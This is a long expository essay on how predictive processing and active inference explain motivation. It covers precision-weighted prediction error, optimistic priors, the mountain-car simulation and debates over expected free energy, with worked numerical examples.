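# How predictive processing explains motivation and goal-directed behaviour

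## Prediction error, precision and the puzzle of desire

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience, psychology and philosophy according to which the mind works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error in those predictions. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as unconscious inference, since the eye receives only light and the perceiver has to work out which objects it came from. The modern theories propose a mechanism for that inference and extend it from perception to movement, attention, feeling and choice. The extension to motivation is among the most disputed, because a theory built on predictions can readily explain what a creature believes, but it is much less obvious how it can explain what the creature wants.

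### Weighing predictions against evidence

These theories centre on the generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes in the world and the body produce sensory input. The causes are hidden because the brain receives only their effects. Reasoning from a known cause to its effects is fairly easy, but working backwards is hard because many causes can produce the same effect. Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, describe a solution in which the brain guesses a cause, uses the model to predict the input it would produce, compares that with the actual input, and adjusts the guess. The difference between the predicted and actual input is the prediction error. In their illustration, a teacher who finds an anonymous note in blue ink asks a suspect to write out the same message and compares the inks. If they don't match, the teacher moves on to the next suspect.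 A brain faces far too many possible causes to try them one by one, so its errors must also indicate how to improve the guess.

The brain makes these guesses at many levels at once. In the visual system, low levels handle local detail and higher levels handle more abstract features, such as which objects are in view. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back whatever it failed to predict. "Prediction" therefore has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech, covering what a lower level should be registering now as well as what will happen next. The mathematician David Mumford proposed this two-way exchange for the cerebral cortex in the early 1990s, and Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a well-known model of the visual cortex on it in 1999. Friston and Parr (2026) retrace this history in *The phantastic organ*.

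Precision is the estimated reliability of a signal or a prediction, measured as the inverse of its variance. It sets how much weight each one gets, and therefore how far a discrepancy between them moves the estimate. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 30. The best estimate is the average of the two numbers, weighted by precision. If the expectation is four times as precise as the reading, the estimate is (4 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 5 = 22 degrees. If the reading is four times as precise as the expectation, the estimate is (1 × 20 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 28 degrees.

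*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) derives a rule that includes this averaging as a special case. Its example is an imaginary animal that judges the size of a piece of food by the light it reflects. Two errors pull on the animal's estimate. One is the gap between the estimate and the size the animal expects food to have, and the other is the gap between the light it receives and the light that food of the estimated size would reflect. The animal divides each gap by its variance and shifts its estimate until the pulls cancel. In the thermometer case they cancel at 22 degrees, where a gap of 2 with a weight of 4 balances a gap of 8 with a weight of 1.

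Bogacz's own example is less simple because the reflected light grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives light of 2, which on its own corresponds to a size of about 1.4. The two variances are equal, but the estimate settles at about 1.6, close to the evidence. A small change in size makes a large change in the predicted light, so the sensory error affects the estimate more than its variance alone would imply.

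Researchers can estimate such weights in people. *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction* reports a joint-action experiment in which a model that combined prior expectation with sensory evidence fitted participants' predictions better than a model using either alone. The median weight given to the evidence was 0.37 in the group that performed above expectation and 0.81 in the group that performed below it. Participants need not have been aware of these weights. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, distinguish precision, which is part of how the generative model works, from the confidence a person feels in a decision. They also review the hypothesis that some hallucinations arise when the brain assigns too much precision to its expectations and too little to its senses, which is roughly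 an extreme version of the 22-degree case.

### Free energy and the two ways to remove an error

Weighted averaging works for one quantity and one reading. In more complex cases, the exact calculation would have to sum over every possible hidden cause, which is usually impractical. This calculation can be avoided by using free energy, a quantity that statisticians borrowed from physics.

It is easiest to approach through surprise, which in this literature is a technical term: the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. If a fish's model gives a probability of 0.99 to being in water, then being in water carries a surprise of about 0.01, while an observation with a probability of 0.01 carries a surprise of about 4.6. A creature that stays alive must keep its surprise low most of the time, but it cannot compute surprise directly, for the reason just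 given. Free energy is a computable upper bound on it. In the notation of *From Representation to Enactment* (2025),

$$F = E_{q(s)}[\ln q(s) - \ln P(o, s)]$$

where *o* is the observation, *s* the hidden state behind it, *P* the generative model, *q* the agent's current belief about the hidden state, and *E* an average taken under that belief. The result equals the surprise plus a gap that is never negative. The gap measures how far the agent's belief lies from the one that exact inference would have delivered. If all the distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the formula becomes more familiar. As the derivation in *Predictive Coding* (2021) shows, what remains to be minimised is a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance, plus some terms for the variances themselves. Under that assumption, reducing free energy and reducing precision-weighted prediction error are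 the same job.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that minimising free energy lowers an upper bound on surprise but may leave the surprise itself unchanged, although writers on the subject often say that it minimises surprise. As long as the observation and the model stay fixed, a better belief can only close the gap between the bound and the surprise. To lower the surprise as well, the agent has to either obtain a different observation through action or change its model.

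There are two ways to remove a prediction error. Someone who expected 20 degrees and reads 30 can revise the prediction and conclude that the room is hot, or change the world by opening a window. On these theories, perception is fundamentally the first operation and action is the second. An error requires one of these responses only if it is precise enough. According to *When the interoceptive and conceptual clash*, the system can ignore an error with too little precision.

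Bodily movement shows how a prediction could make itself true. On Friston and Parr's account, the brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were already where it is going. The actual signals differ, and reflexes in the spinal cord adjust the muscles until they match, so the prediction serves as a motor command. Friston and Parr illustrate this with a simulated arm whose generative model contains a sequence of states, each associated with a place that attracts the finger. The model predicts what the joints should register at each point, forces on the joints cancel the errors, and the arm traces loops that resemble handwritten letters. One of the model's internal units responded to downstrokes but not to upstrokes, both while the simulated agent was writing and, with a slight delay, while it only saw the same movement, as if watching someone else write. A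 single representation therefore served for both making a movement and seeing it. A good part of the dispute over desire is about whether a single kind of state can likewise serve for both believing and wanting.

### Predictive coding, active inference and the free energy principle

Writers in this literature often confuse three recurring names. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) complain in *A tale of two densities* that this confusion has led to systematic misreadings of the theory's central terms.

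Predictive coding is a scheme of neural signalling based on a method engineers developed in the 1950s to compress data. If the receiver can predict most of a message, the sender only needs to transmit the rest. In the cortical version, predictions travel down the hierarchy and errors travel up. Shaw and colleagues give the usual proposal about the wiring, which is specific enough for physiologists to test: cells in the deep layers of the cortex carry the predictions, and cells in the superficial layers carry the errors.

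Active inference is a formal theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce free energy. In its simpler version, the agent's model supplies predictions and reflexes fulfil them, as in the handwriting simulation. A more elaborate version also models the consequences of the agent's actions, so the agent can plan by comparing courses of action using a score called expected free energy.

Defenders of the free energy principle make a much broader claim, that any system that maintains itself in a characteristic range of states can be described as if it were minimising free energy under a model of its surroundings. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give brains, bacteria and birch trees as examples. This breadth appeals to people who hope to unify the sciences of life and mind, but it limits what the principle can explain about motivation.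 If the principle applies to a birch tree as much as to a rat, it cannot by itself explain what the rat's wanting consists in. That explanation has to come from the rat's particular generative model and how the rat's brain uses it.

"Predictive processing" is the loosest of these labels. The philosopher Andy Clark popularised it in 2013. According to Friston and Parr, he wanted a name that included action, which predictive coding seemed to leave out, without accepting everything in the free energy principle. Usage still varies. The Alignment Forum's *Predictive Processing* page, for example, restricts the term to perception and uses "active inference" for action. The argument about desire concerns the wider sense, because it responds to the claim that predictive processing covers action.

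### Belief, desire and the hungry creature

Everyday explanations of action appeal to beliefs and desires. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants some bread and believes that there is bread in the cupboard. If she finds the cupboard empty, she should give up her belief because it was wrong. Her desire was not wrong, and if anything should change to fit it, it is the contents of the cupboard. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire.

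The Humean theory of motivation is named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. As *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) defines it, the theory holds that explaining an action done for the sake of a goal requires both a belief and a desire, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires can motivate. "Desire" here includes urges and cravings, but also approving of something, preferring it, or judging it worth doing.

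Junker and colleagues point out that an opponent of the Humean theory can accept that there are two directions of fit and still hold that a single kind of state is capable of both. Such a state would sometimes change to match the world and sometimes lead us to change the world to match it. The two sides disagree about whether the two directions require two kinds of state.

Predictive processing, at least in its strictest form, does not treat beliefs and desires as separate kinds of mental state. Yon and colleagues give the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever for food. The traditional explanation is that the rat wants food and has learned that the lever delivers it. On the strict predictive account, the rat presses because it expects to press, and it expects to press because it expects not to be hungry.

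The thermometer example shows the problem with that explanation. With the expectation of 20 degrees four times as precise as the reading of 30, the estimate was 22, and the remaining weighted squared errors add up to 4 × 2² + 1 × 8² = 80. Opening the window until the thermometer reads 20 would reduce the total to zero, but so would changing the expectation to 30, so the sum gives no reason to prefer opening the window. The same problem arises with hunger. A creature predicts that it is fed, and signals from its body contradict the prediction. It can look for food, which takes effort and may be dangerous, or it can stop predicting that it is fed, which seems to involve neither. Reducing prediction error doesn't by itself explain why the creature looks for food.

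Natural selection would no doubt have removed creatures that avoided prediction error without looking for food. This explains why such creatures are rare, but not what makes the others look for food. Precision supplies part of an answer, because a sufficiently precise prediction barely changes when the evidence contradicts it. That leaves the question of why the prediction of being fed should be so precise when the prediction of bread in the cupboard is not. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers the difficulty serious for any purely predictive model. Klein introduces it through the best-known version of the puzzle, which is why a creature bent on avoiding prediction error would not shut itself in a dark room.

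The literature offers four main answers. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark argues that desires are themselves predictions, and that some of them, because of their place in the system, cause action instead of being revised to fit the evidence. Planning models of active inference give the agent preferences about future outcomes, and the agent chooses the course of action that it expects to serve them best while also reducing its uncertainty. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, appeal to the living body, whose needs give certain predictions priority and whose feelings help turn them into motives. Yon and colleagues think that desire should not be reduced to prediction, and that a science of behaviour needs states that track what is valuable to the agent as well as what is probable.

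## Desires as predictions that resist revision

The view that desires are predictions is best supported for bodily movement, where its defenders can describe how a prediction could bring about what it predicts, down to the receptors in the muscles. They then extend the same mechanism from movements such as raising an arm to desires such as wanting a meal.

### How a prediction raises an arm

In the nineteenth century, Hermann Lotze and William James proposed that the idea of a movement's sensory effects triggers the movement. One difficulty for this ideomotor theory is that people can imagine raising an arm, or watch someone else do it, without moving their own. In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese (2017) adds that someone who thinks of a raised arm can also see and feel that the arm is down, and this evidence should cancel the idea before it has any effect. Wiese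 argues that active inference removes both difficulties by adjusting precision.

When someone is about to raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, including proprioceptive signals about the position and tension of the muscles and joints. Just before the movement, it lowers the estimated precision of the evidence that the arm is down. If it gave that evidence its usual weight, it would revise the prediction and the arm would stay where it was. The unrevised prediction goes to the spinal cord, where its mismatch with signals from stretch receptors in the muscles excites the motor neurons, and the arm rises.

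Adams, Shipp and Friston worked out the spinal part of this account in 2013, and Wiese builds on it. In their version, voluntary movements use the same circuits as ordinary reflexes. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, the tap changes the signal from the muscle and the leg kicks. In a voluntary movement, the brain instead changes the prediction that the spinal cord compares with this signal.

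The proprioceptive error must therefore be weighted heavily in the spinal cord, or the muscles will not contract, but lightly on its way up to the brain, or the brain will revise the prediction. Writers often mention only one of these requirements, which is why some appear to hold that action needs precise proprioceptive errors and others that it needs imprecise ones.

The averaging rule from the thermometer example roughly shows how the weighting works. Suppose the brain predicts that an arm is at 90 degrees, while the signal from the muscles indicates 0. If the prediction is four times as precise as the signal, the estimate is 72 degrees, and the spinal cord receives a prediction far from the arm's actual position. If the signal is four times as precise, the estimate is 18 degrees, and the muscles pull much less strongly, so they may not lift the arm.

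In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) uses the same mechanism to explain why imagining a movement does not cause it. When someone imagines reaching for a cup, the brain lowers the precision, or weight, of the proprioceptive errors, so they do not trigger the reflexes. The rest of the generative model runs as usual and predicts the likely consequences of the reach. Clark explains watching another person reach in the same way, so that doing, imagining and observing differ mainly in precision. If that is right, changing the precision is enough to turn imagining an action into performing it, without a separate desire.

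### Commands, copies and costs

The usual theories of motor control, which borrow from engineering, need more parts than predictive processing does. An inverse model works out which muscle commands would produce a desired result. Because many movements could produce it, the model also needs a cost function, a rule that scores movements by, for instance, how jerky or tiring they are. The brain sends the chosen command to the muscles and a copy of it, the efference copy, to a forward model, which predicts how the movement will feel.

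Active inference keeps the forward model but needs no separate motor command to work out or copy, because the spinal reflexes find the contractions that fulfil a prediction. The agent's expectations take over the role of the cost function, so a person whose model predicts smooth reaches will reach smoothly. Defenders think this approach is more flexible, because an expectation can describe a whole path, while a reward or cost typically specifies only which states are good or bad. They do not think it reduces computation. Friston concedes that the problem is as hard as before, and the difficulty now lies in learning a good enough model.

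Anatomy provides some evidence that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than commands. If it issued commands, its outgoing connections should resemble the ascending connections of the visual system, which drive their targets directly. Adams and colleagues argue that they look more like the visual system's descending connections, which carry predictions according to predictive coding. They also cite experiments on monkeys in which half a second of electrical stimulation at one point in the motor cortex moved the arm to a particular place, wherever it had started. This suggests that the signal encodes the arm's final position rather than the movements needed to reach it. Other physiologists doubt that such long stimulation reveals much about normal activity.

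Behavioural evidence also suggests that people discount sensations while they move. In force-matching experiments, participants who try to reproduce a force they have felt press too hard when they use their own finger, but not when they control a robot with a joystick. Defenders of the efference copy say self-made touch feels weak because the forward model predicts it well. According to active inference, it feels weak because the brain has to lower the precision of touch in order to move. Only the second explanation implies that movement should also weaken unpredictable touch, and Wiese cites studies in which people who were moving felt an experimenter's touch less strongly.

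Experiments on tickling are harder to interpret. Blakemore and colleagues reported in 1999 that people's own touch tickled more when a robot delayed or diverted it, as the efference-copy theory predicts. Van Doorn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with disturbances the participants did not notice, and the touch tickled no more than usual. Wiese concludes that noticing the disturbance had drawn attention to the sensation, raising its precision. But when van Doorn's team told participants to look out for disturbances, even touch they had not produced themselves tickled less, which the team attributed to the search drawing attention away from the sensation. An account in which attention can shift toward or away from the sensation can fit both results, so the tickling experiments support it less than the force experiments do.

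A theorist can also reject this account of movement but keep the rest of predictive processing. *Action Prevents Error* (2017) raises several problems for active inference and defends an alternative compatible with the framework's core commitments.

### Extending the mechanism to wanting

To extend the account from movement to desire, defenders posit optimistic priors, which are predictions of a favourable state that resist revision and so drive action. For example, a creature might expect a full stomach or a body temperature of about 37 degrees. As its stomach empties, the prediction error grows. If the creature cannot give up the prediction, it can remove the error only by eating. Junker and colleagues note that such a creature is also optimistic about its surroundings, because it expects to be able to meet its needs there.

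In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) set out to show that expectations alone could produce goal-directed behaviour. In a preliminary simulation, an agent expected to travel along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic path that loops around two centres. Nothing in its environment moved that way, and everything there came to rest unless the agent acted. The agent's expectation was so precise that contrary evidence barely shifted it, and the agent drove itself around the loops.

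The main simulation uses the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. A car in a valley must park at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. It must first back up the opposite slope, away from its goal, to gather momentum. A conventional agent learns how much future reward to expect from each combination of position and speed, then moves towards those with higher expected reward.

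Friston and colleagues gave their agent no rewards or values. They built a training environment with extra forces that carried the car to the hilltop by the roundabout route. For 16 trials, they pushed the car away at random and let these forces bring it back. The agent could not act during these trials, but it learned how the car moved. Then they removed the extra forces and let the agent act. It still expected the car to back up, gather speed and climb, and it acted to correct any departure from that path. The car reached the top, and the agent kept applying a little force to hold it there. An unexpected wind made almost no difference because the agent's actions countered it.

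The researchers then gradually lowered the precision of the learned expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth cautiously and built up more momentum than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped moving against gravity. Friston and colleagues compare this with the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggest that the neurotransmitter dopamine may encode precision. In *The computational neurology of movement under active inference*, Parr, Limanowski and colleagues later applied the same approach to a simulated clinical examination of the motor system. The mountain-car result appeals to those who want to explain motivation with a single kind of state, because the agent had learned the same route throughout and its apparent loss of motivation came entirely from a loss of precision.

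The simulation shows that a prediction can guide the pursuit of a goal once someone has installed the prediction and protected it from revision. Junker and colleagues observe that the agent saw the correct solution before it could act. Friston and colleagues supplied the goal by tuning the training forces so that the car would end up at the hilltop. They also switched off learning during the test. An agent that kept learning would have met evidence that cars do not drift up hills by themselves, and the simulation does not show whether its expectation would have survived.

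In a later version of the problem, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) gave the agent a cost function, and the agent found its goal almost immediately. In another, *Simulating Active Inference Processes by Message Passing* (2019) had the agent look 20 steps ahead, and it inferred for itself that it had to back away from the goal first.

The philosopher Miller Tate asks what a theory of motivation has to explain. For Miller Tate, a state initiates an action only if it helps to cause the action and, for as long as it lasts, guarantees an attempt. Seeing a ladder helps a person to climb it but doesn't guarantee an attempt, since people often see ladders without trying to climb them. A motivating state must also guide the movement by shaping its overall course, and control it by keeping it on track when circumstances change.

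Miller Tate's theory ties motivation to predictions so precise that no realistic evidence could overturn them. When someone intends to pick up a coffee cup, the brain predicts that the cup is in the hand. As long as it holds that prediction, only action can remove the error, so the person must try to pick up the cup. From this, the brain derives precise predictions of how the reaching arm will feel, which determine the path of the movement, and imprecise predictions of where the cup is, which vision can easily correct. If a colleague nudges the cup, the brain updates its estimate of where the cup is, then updates how the reach should feel, and the arm changes course. The brain discounts evidence about the arm but uses evidence about the cup, so the theory allows people to respond to their surroundings as they act.

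This meets all of Miller Tate's criteria, but it assumes from the start that the crucial prediction has extraordinary precision. The theory is better at describing what an intention does than at explaining why a person has that particular intention. Junker and colleagues also report Klein's worry that a prediction so well protected from revision could not change when the agent learns that its goal was a bad one.

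Clark's *Beyond desire?* extends the account from single actions to the whole range of things people want. It treats desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape more specific predictions over shorter and longer periods. A lasting wish to be fit, for instance, might be a standing expectation that leads a person to predict, on a particular morning, that she will go for a run. This prediction specifies what she would observe if she ran, as a belief could, and is poised to bring the run about, as a desire would be. How strongly it moves her depends on how precise it is compared with competing predictions. If she stays in bed, a prediction of warmth was more precise. On this view, the difference between believing and wanting depends on a prediction's precision and its position among other predictions, and can shift from one moment to the next.

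### Misrepresenting the present

On this account, a person about to act seems to get something wrong. Wiese thinks the brain misjudges precision. Just before a movement, it treats signals from the arm as less reliable than they are, however clear they may be. Metzinger accepts this consequence in *The Problem of Mental Action*, calling the initiation of action "a functionally adequate form of self-deception". Wiese argues that the error itself reliably helps, and is not just a side effect of something else that helps, because the arm would not move without it. The error occurs in a brain process, usually an unconscious one, and is not something the person does.

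Perceiving sensations accurately might even be worse than discounting them. People with schizophrenia do better than others at force matching, which suggests that they discount their sensations less. Wiese describes simulations by Brown and colleagues in which the agent's sensory precision stayed high, so it could move only because the precision of its predictions rose too. This produced a very precise error, which the agent explained by inferring that an outside force was pushing against it. Brown and colleagues liken this false inference to a delusion.

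The prediction that the arm is already up seems more plainly false. Wiese considers the reply that this prediction resembles a desire, which is not mistaken just because the world does not yet match it. He hesitates to rely on this reply because, in active inference, the same representations serve perception and action and may have no single direction of fit. The reply is also awkward for the one-state view, because it avoids calling the prediction false by treating it as a desire. Defenders of that view have to add that the same state functions as a desire before the movement and as a belief after it.

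Junker and colleagues extend Wiese's objection from the body to the environment. They argue that an agent that relies on optimistic priors has to keep expecting food and warmth in places that offer neither. Briefly discounting the signals from an arm does little harm, but this error would be far more serious, because an animal that overestimates the food around it will prepare badly for winter.

Defenders can answer that only the prediction of the goal has to resist evidence, while predictions about the surroundings stay open to correction. They can also use Clark's point about time. A woman who is hungry at seven can correctly predict that she will have eaten by eight. But her hunger at seven does not contradict that prediction, so there is no error to make her get up. The prediction has to generate others about what she is doing now, such as walking to the kitchen, which are false only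 briefly and as harmlessly as the prediction of a raised arm. The mountain-car agent learned its intermediate steps in training, but a creature without such training has to find them by comparing the results of different courses of action.

### What sets the precision

In the account so far, the brain raises one precision and lowers another at exactly the right moment, but what picks that moment is still unexplained. If it is an inner controller that wants the arm to go up, the theory has explained a person's desire by appealing to another desire inside the person.

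Clark answers that the brain predicts precision along with everything else. It uses the task, the surroundings and the state of the body to form expectations about which signals will be reliable, and those expectations set the weights. A driver who enters fog trusts her eyes less without having to decide to. The formal models have no separate controller either. In the scheme Friston and colleagues use, a single procedure for reducing free energy estimates the state of the world, the parameters of the model and the precisions.

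Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole renewed the challenge in 2017 with the case of voluntary attention. Predictive processing equates attention with adjusting precision, yet people can shift their attention at will, and they argued that the theory cannot account for this voluntary control. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark replies that they attribute such shifts to desires without analysing what desires are. In his view, changes in what the person believes can explain the shifts.

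This removes the inner agent, but it is hard to reconcile with Wiese's defence of useful error. If the brain set precision by reliability alone, it would weight the signals from a resting arm according to their reliability, and the arm would stay at rest. Something else must affect the weights when a person acts. Defenders might say that the brain has learned to expect low precision at the start of a movement because earlier movements that began this way went on to remove the error. That would be learning from results, which is close to learning what brings reward. Kiverstein and colleagues give feeling a role in setting precision, and other theorists propose that a hierarchy concerned with motivation sets it. On either proposal, the weights depend on what matters to the creature as well as on how reliable its signals are.

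## Desires as preferences about future outcomes

A hungry woman in an unfamiliar house has no learned route to a meal, but she can work one out by imagining what would happen if she tried the kitchen, walked to a shop or went back to bed. Active inference researchers usually model this kind of planning using a 2015 proposal by Karl Friston and several co-workers that an agent scores each course of action by its expected free energy, *G*, and tends to follow the one with the lowest score.

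Under this proposal, a planning agent can want food while accepting that it is hungry and that the nearest cupboard is empty, unlike an agent with optimistic priors. It represents its goals as a separate probability distribution over outcomes, and chooses what to do by comparing that distribution with what each plan would probably bring about.

### The decision model

The model divides time into steps. At each step the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

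Three tables of probabilities, *A*, *B* and *C*, represent what the agent knows and wants. *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state: if there is coffee at the back of a dim cupboard, the agent might see it nine times out of ten. *B* gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, such as the chance of being in the kitchen after walking down the hall. *C* contains the agent's prior preferences, giving higher probabilities to the outcomes it favours more. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, compare the role of *C* to that of a utility function in economics.

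A policy here is a sequence of actions, such as walking to the kitchen and then opening the left-hand cupboard. In reinforcement learning, the word means a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in, which is more flexible than a fixed sequence.

To evaluate a policy, the agent first infers the present state by reducing ordinary free energy, as in perception. It then uses *B* to forecast the states the policy would lead to and *A* to forecast what it would observe in those states, and compares the forecast with *C*.

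The agent's forecast has to stay separate from its preferences, *C*. Earlier writers sometimes treated *C* as part of the generative model, but Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that this can leave an agent unable to want anything unlikely. If adding the preferences changes neither the observations the agent expects from a given state nor the states it infers from a given observation, then the states it prefers must be exactly the states it already expected. Champion and colleagues therefore call *C* a target distribution and keep it outside the model. It is disputed whether such a target is still a prediction or is a desire written in the notation of probability.

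### Two ways to write the score

One common formula for expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where *π* is the policy, *q* the agent's forecast, and *P(o|s)* the entries of *A*. The risk is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero if the forecast observations match the preferred ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The ambiguity is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the observations that the agent would receive in the states it expects to reach. A dark cellar is ambiguous because even someone who knew exactly what was in it could not say what they would see.

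The other formula is

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_{q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} - \underbrace{E_{q(o|\pi)}[\ln C(o)]}_{\text{expected log preference}}$$

The information gain measures how much the observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Both terms have a minus sign, so a policy gets a low score if it leads to preferred outcomes, if the agent learns something from it, or both.

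The two formulas agree if the agent's forecasts use the same table *A* as its model and its beliefs follow Bayes' rule. By that rule, the ratio of *q(s|o,π)* to *q(s|π)* equals the ratio of *P(o|s)* to *q(o|π)*. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the expected information gain is the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity. This is the agent's uncertainty about what it will see, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state. Substituting this into the second formula gives the ambiguity, minus the entropy of the forecast observations, minus the expected log preference. The last two terms together are the risk.

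A simple example shows that the two formulas agree. Suppose the agent is certain that a dim cupboard contains coffee but has only a 0.9 probability of seeing it, and that its preferences are 0.9 for seeing coffee and 0.1 for not seeing it. The predicted observations match the preferences, so the risk is zero and the ambiguity is 0.325, which gives a *G* of 0.325. In the other formula, the information gain is zero because the agent has nothing to learn about the contents, and the expected log preference is −0.325, so *G* is again 0.325.

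Researchers often use a T-shaped maze to illustrate how information can motivate an agent. In the variant that *Generalised free energy and active inference* describes, one arm contains a reward, another contains nothing, which the agent finds aversive, and a third contains a cue to where the reward is. The cue is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but if the two possible reward locations are equally likely, seeing it gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693, which lowers *G*. An agent that considered only the immediate appeal of each place would have no reason to visit the cue.

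Once the agent has scored its policies, it gives each a probability proportional to exp(−*G*), a rule known as a softmax. The agent therefore favours policies with lower *G*, slightly when the differences are small and almost exclusively when they are large.

### Three cupboards

Suppose an agent wants coffee and can open one of three cupboards. The first certainly contains coffee, the second contains it with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.5. The agent sees exactly what is in the cupboard it opens, so there is no ambiguity and *G* consists of risk alone. Its preferences are 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for no coffee.

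For the first cupboard, *G* is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. For the second it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044, and for the third it is about 0.511. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of roughly 37, 39 and 24 per cent. The agent slightly favours the second cupboard, which has a one in five chance of being empty, over the first, which is certain to contain what it wants.

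This is because *G* measures how far the forecast is from the preferred distribution. A cupboard with coffee nine times in ten would match that distribution perfectly and score zero. A forecast of 0.8 is closer to 0.9 by this measure than a forecast of 1 is.

With preferences of 0.999 and 0.001, the certain cupboard now scores 0.001, the second 0.882 and the third 2.761, and the agent opens the certain one about 68 per cent of the time. The certain cupboard ranks ahead of the second once the preference for coffee passes about 0.924.

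In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) explain the change by deriving preferences from rewards. They make the preference for a state proportional to exp(*βR*), where *R* is the state's reward and *β* measures how strongly the agent is motivated to obtain it. If coffee has a reward of 1 and its absence a reward of 0, preferences of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a *β* of about 2.2, and preferences of 0.999 and 0.001 to a *β* of about 6.9. They prove that as *β* grows without limit, the policy with the lowest *G* is also one with the highest expected reward. If several policies tie on reward, the agent picks the one that spreads probability most evenly over future states.

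The same tendency towards openness explains the odd choice of cupboard. Da Costa and colleagues also write *G*, for observed states, as the expected surprise relative to the preferences minus the entropy of the forecast. The 0.8 cupboard has a higher expected surprise than the certain one, 0.545 against 0.105, but the agent subtracts 0.500 because the outcome is uncertain. In the information formula, that 0.500 is the amount the agent would learn by looking inside. The same number can therefore be described psychologically in two quite different ways, as a wish for outcomes to come in the preferred proportions or as curiosity about what a cupboard contains.

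Matching a distribution suits some goals, such as keeping body temperature within a range, because a target with some spread describes them better than a single best value. It is less suited to a desire for coffee. Preferences of 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for no coffee could describe a person who would like coffee on nine mornings out of ten, or a person who always wants coffee, but only mildly. Only the first person has any reason to want a morning without it. Even when *C* is used to measure how much someone wants something, it also sets how much variety the agent will accept.

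### Whether the score follows from free energy

Much of the appeal of *G* comes from the claim that it is not arbitrary. If an agent reduces free energy when it perceives and acts, then it should presumably also plan to reduce free energy in the future, and the balance between pursuing goals and seeking information would follow from a single principle. Parr and Friston give the usual argument, a *reductio ad absurdum*. An agent acts on its beliefs about which policies it will follow. If it didn't believe that it would choose policies that minimise expected free energy, it would infer, and so carry out, policies that don't minimise it. It would then not minimise free energy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

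Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument works only if it is already clear what the free energy of a future is. The literature had assumed that it is *G*. They construct another candidate by taking the ordinary formula for free energy, conditioning it on a policy and averaging over the observations that the policy might produce. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

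$$\text{FEF} = E[\ln q(s|o) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)], \qquad G = E[\ln q(s|\pi) - \ln \tilde{P}(o,s)]$$

Here $\tilde{P}$ is a version of the generative model that the modeller has biased towards the preferred outcomes. The formulas differ only in the first term, where FEF uses the beliefs the agent would have after the future observation, as ordinary free energy does, and *G* uses the beliefs it would have beforehand.

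That small difference determines whether gaining information counts for or against a plan. Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from where they started, which keeps a perceiver from reading too much into a single observation. When applied to the future, the same penalty counts against any plan that would change the agent's beliefs. Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising FEF would try to obtain preferred observations while exploring as little as possible. They also show that *G* equals FEF minus the expected information gain, so curiosity enters the score "by construction".

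With preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, the FEF of the three cupboards is 0.105, 0.545 and 1.204, so an agent that used the FEF would go to the certain cupboard. The information gains are 0, 0.500 and 0.693. Subtracting them from the FEF gives the original scores of 0.105, 0.044 and 0.511.

A further objection is that *G* is not an upper bound on the surprise that the agent should expect relative to its preferences. FEF is such a bound, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise. *G* is normally lower than the expected surprise, and the agent can reduce *G* by gathering information without reducing the expected surprise.

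Millidge and colleagues do not object to using *G* to model behaviour. They suggest another score, the divergence between the states and observations the agent predicts and those it would like. This score includes the same information gain as *G*, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use a single quantity to perceive and plan. It also favours states in which observations vary, which is roughly the opposite of avoiding ambiguity. They limit their conclusions to models with discrete time steps and leave open whether a derivation exists in continuous time.

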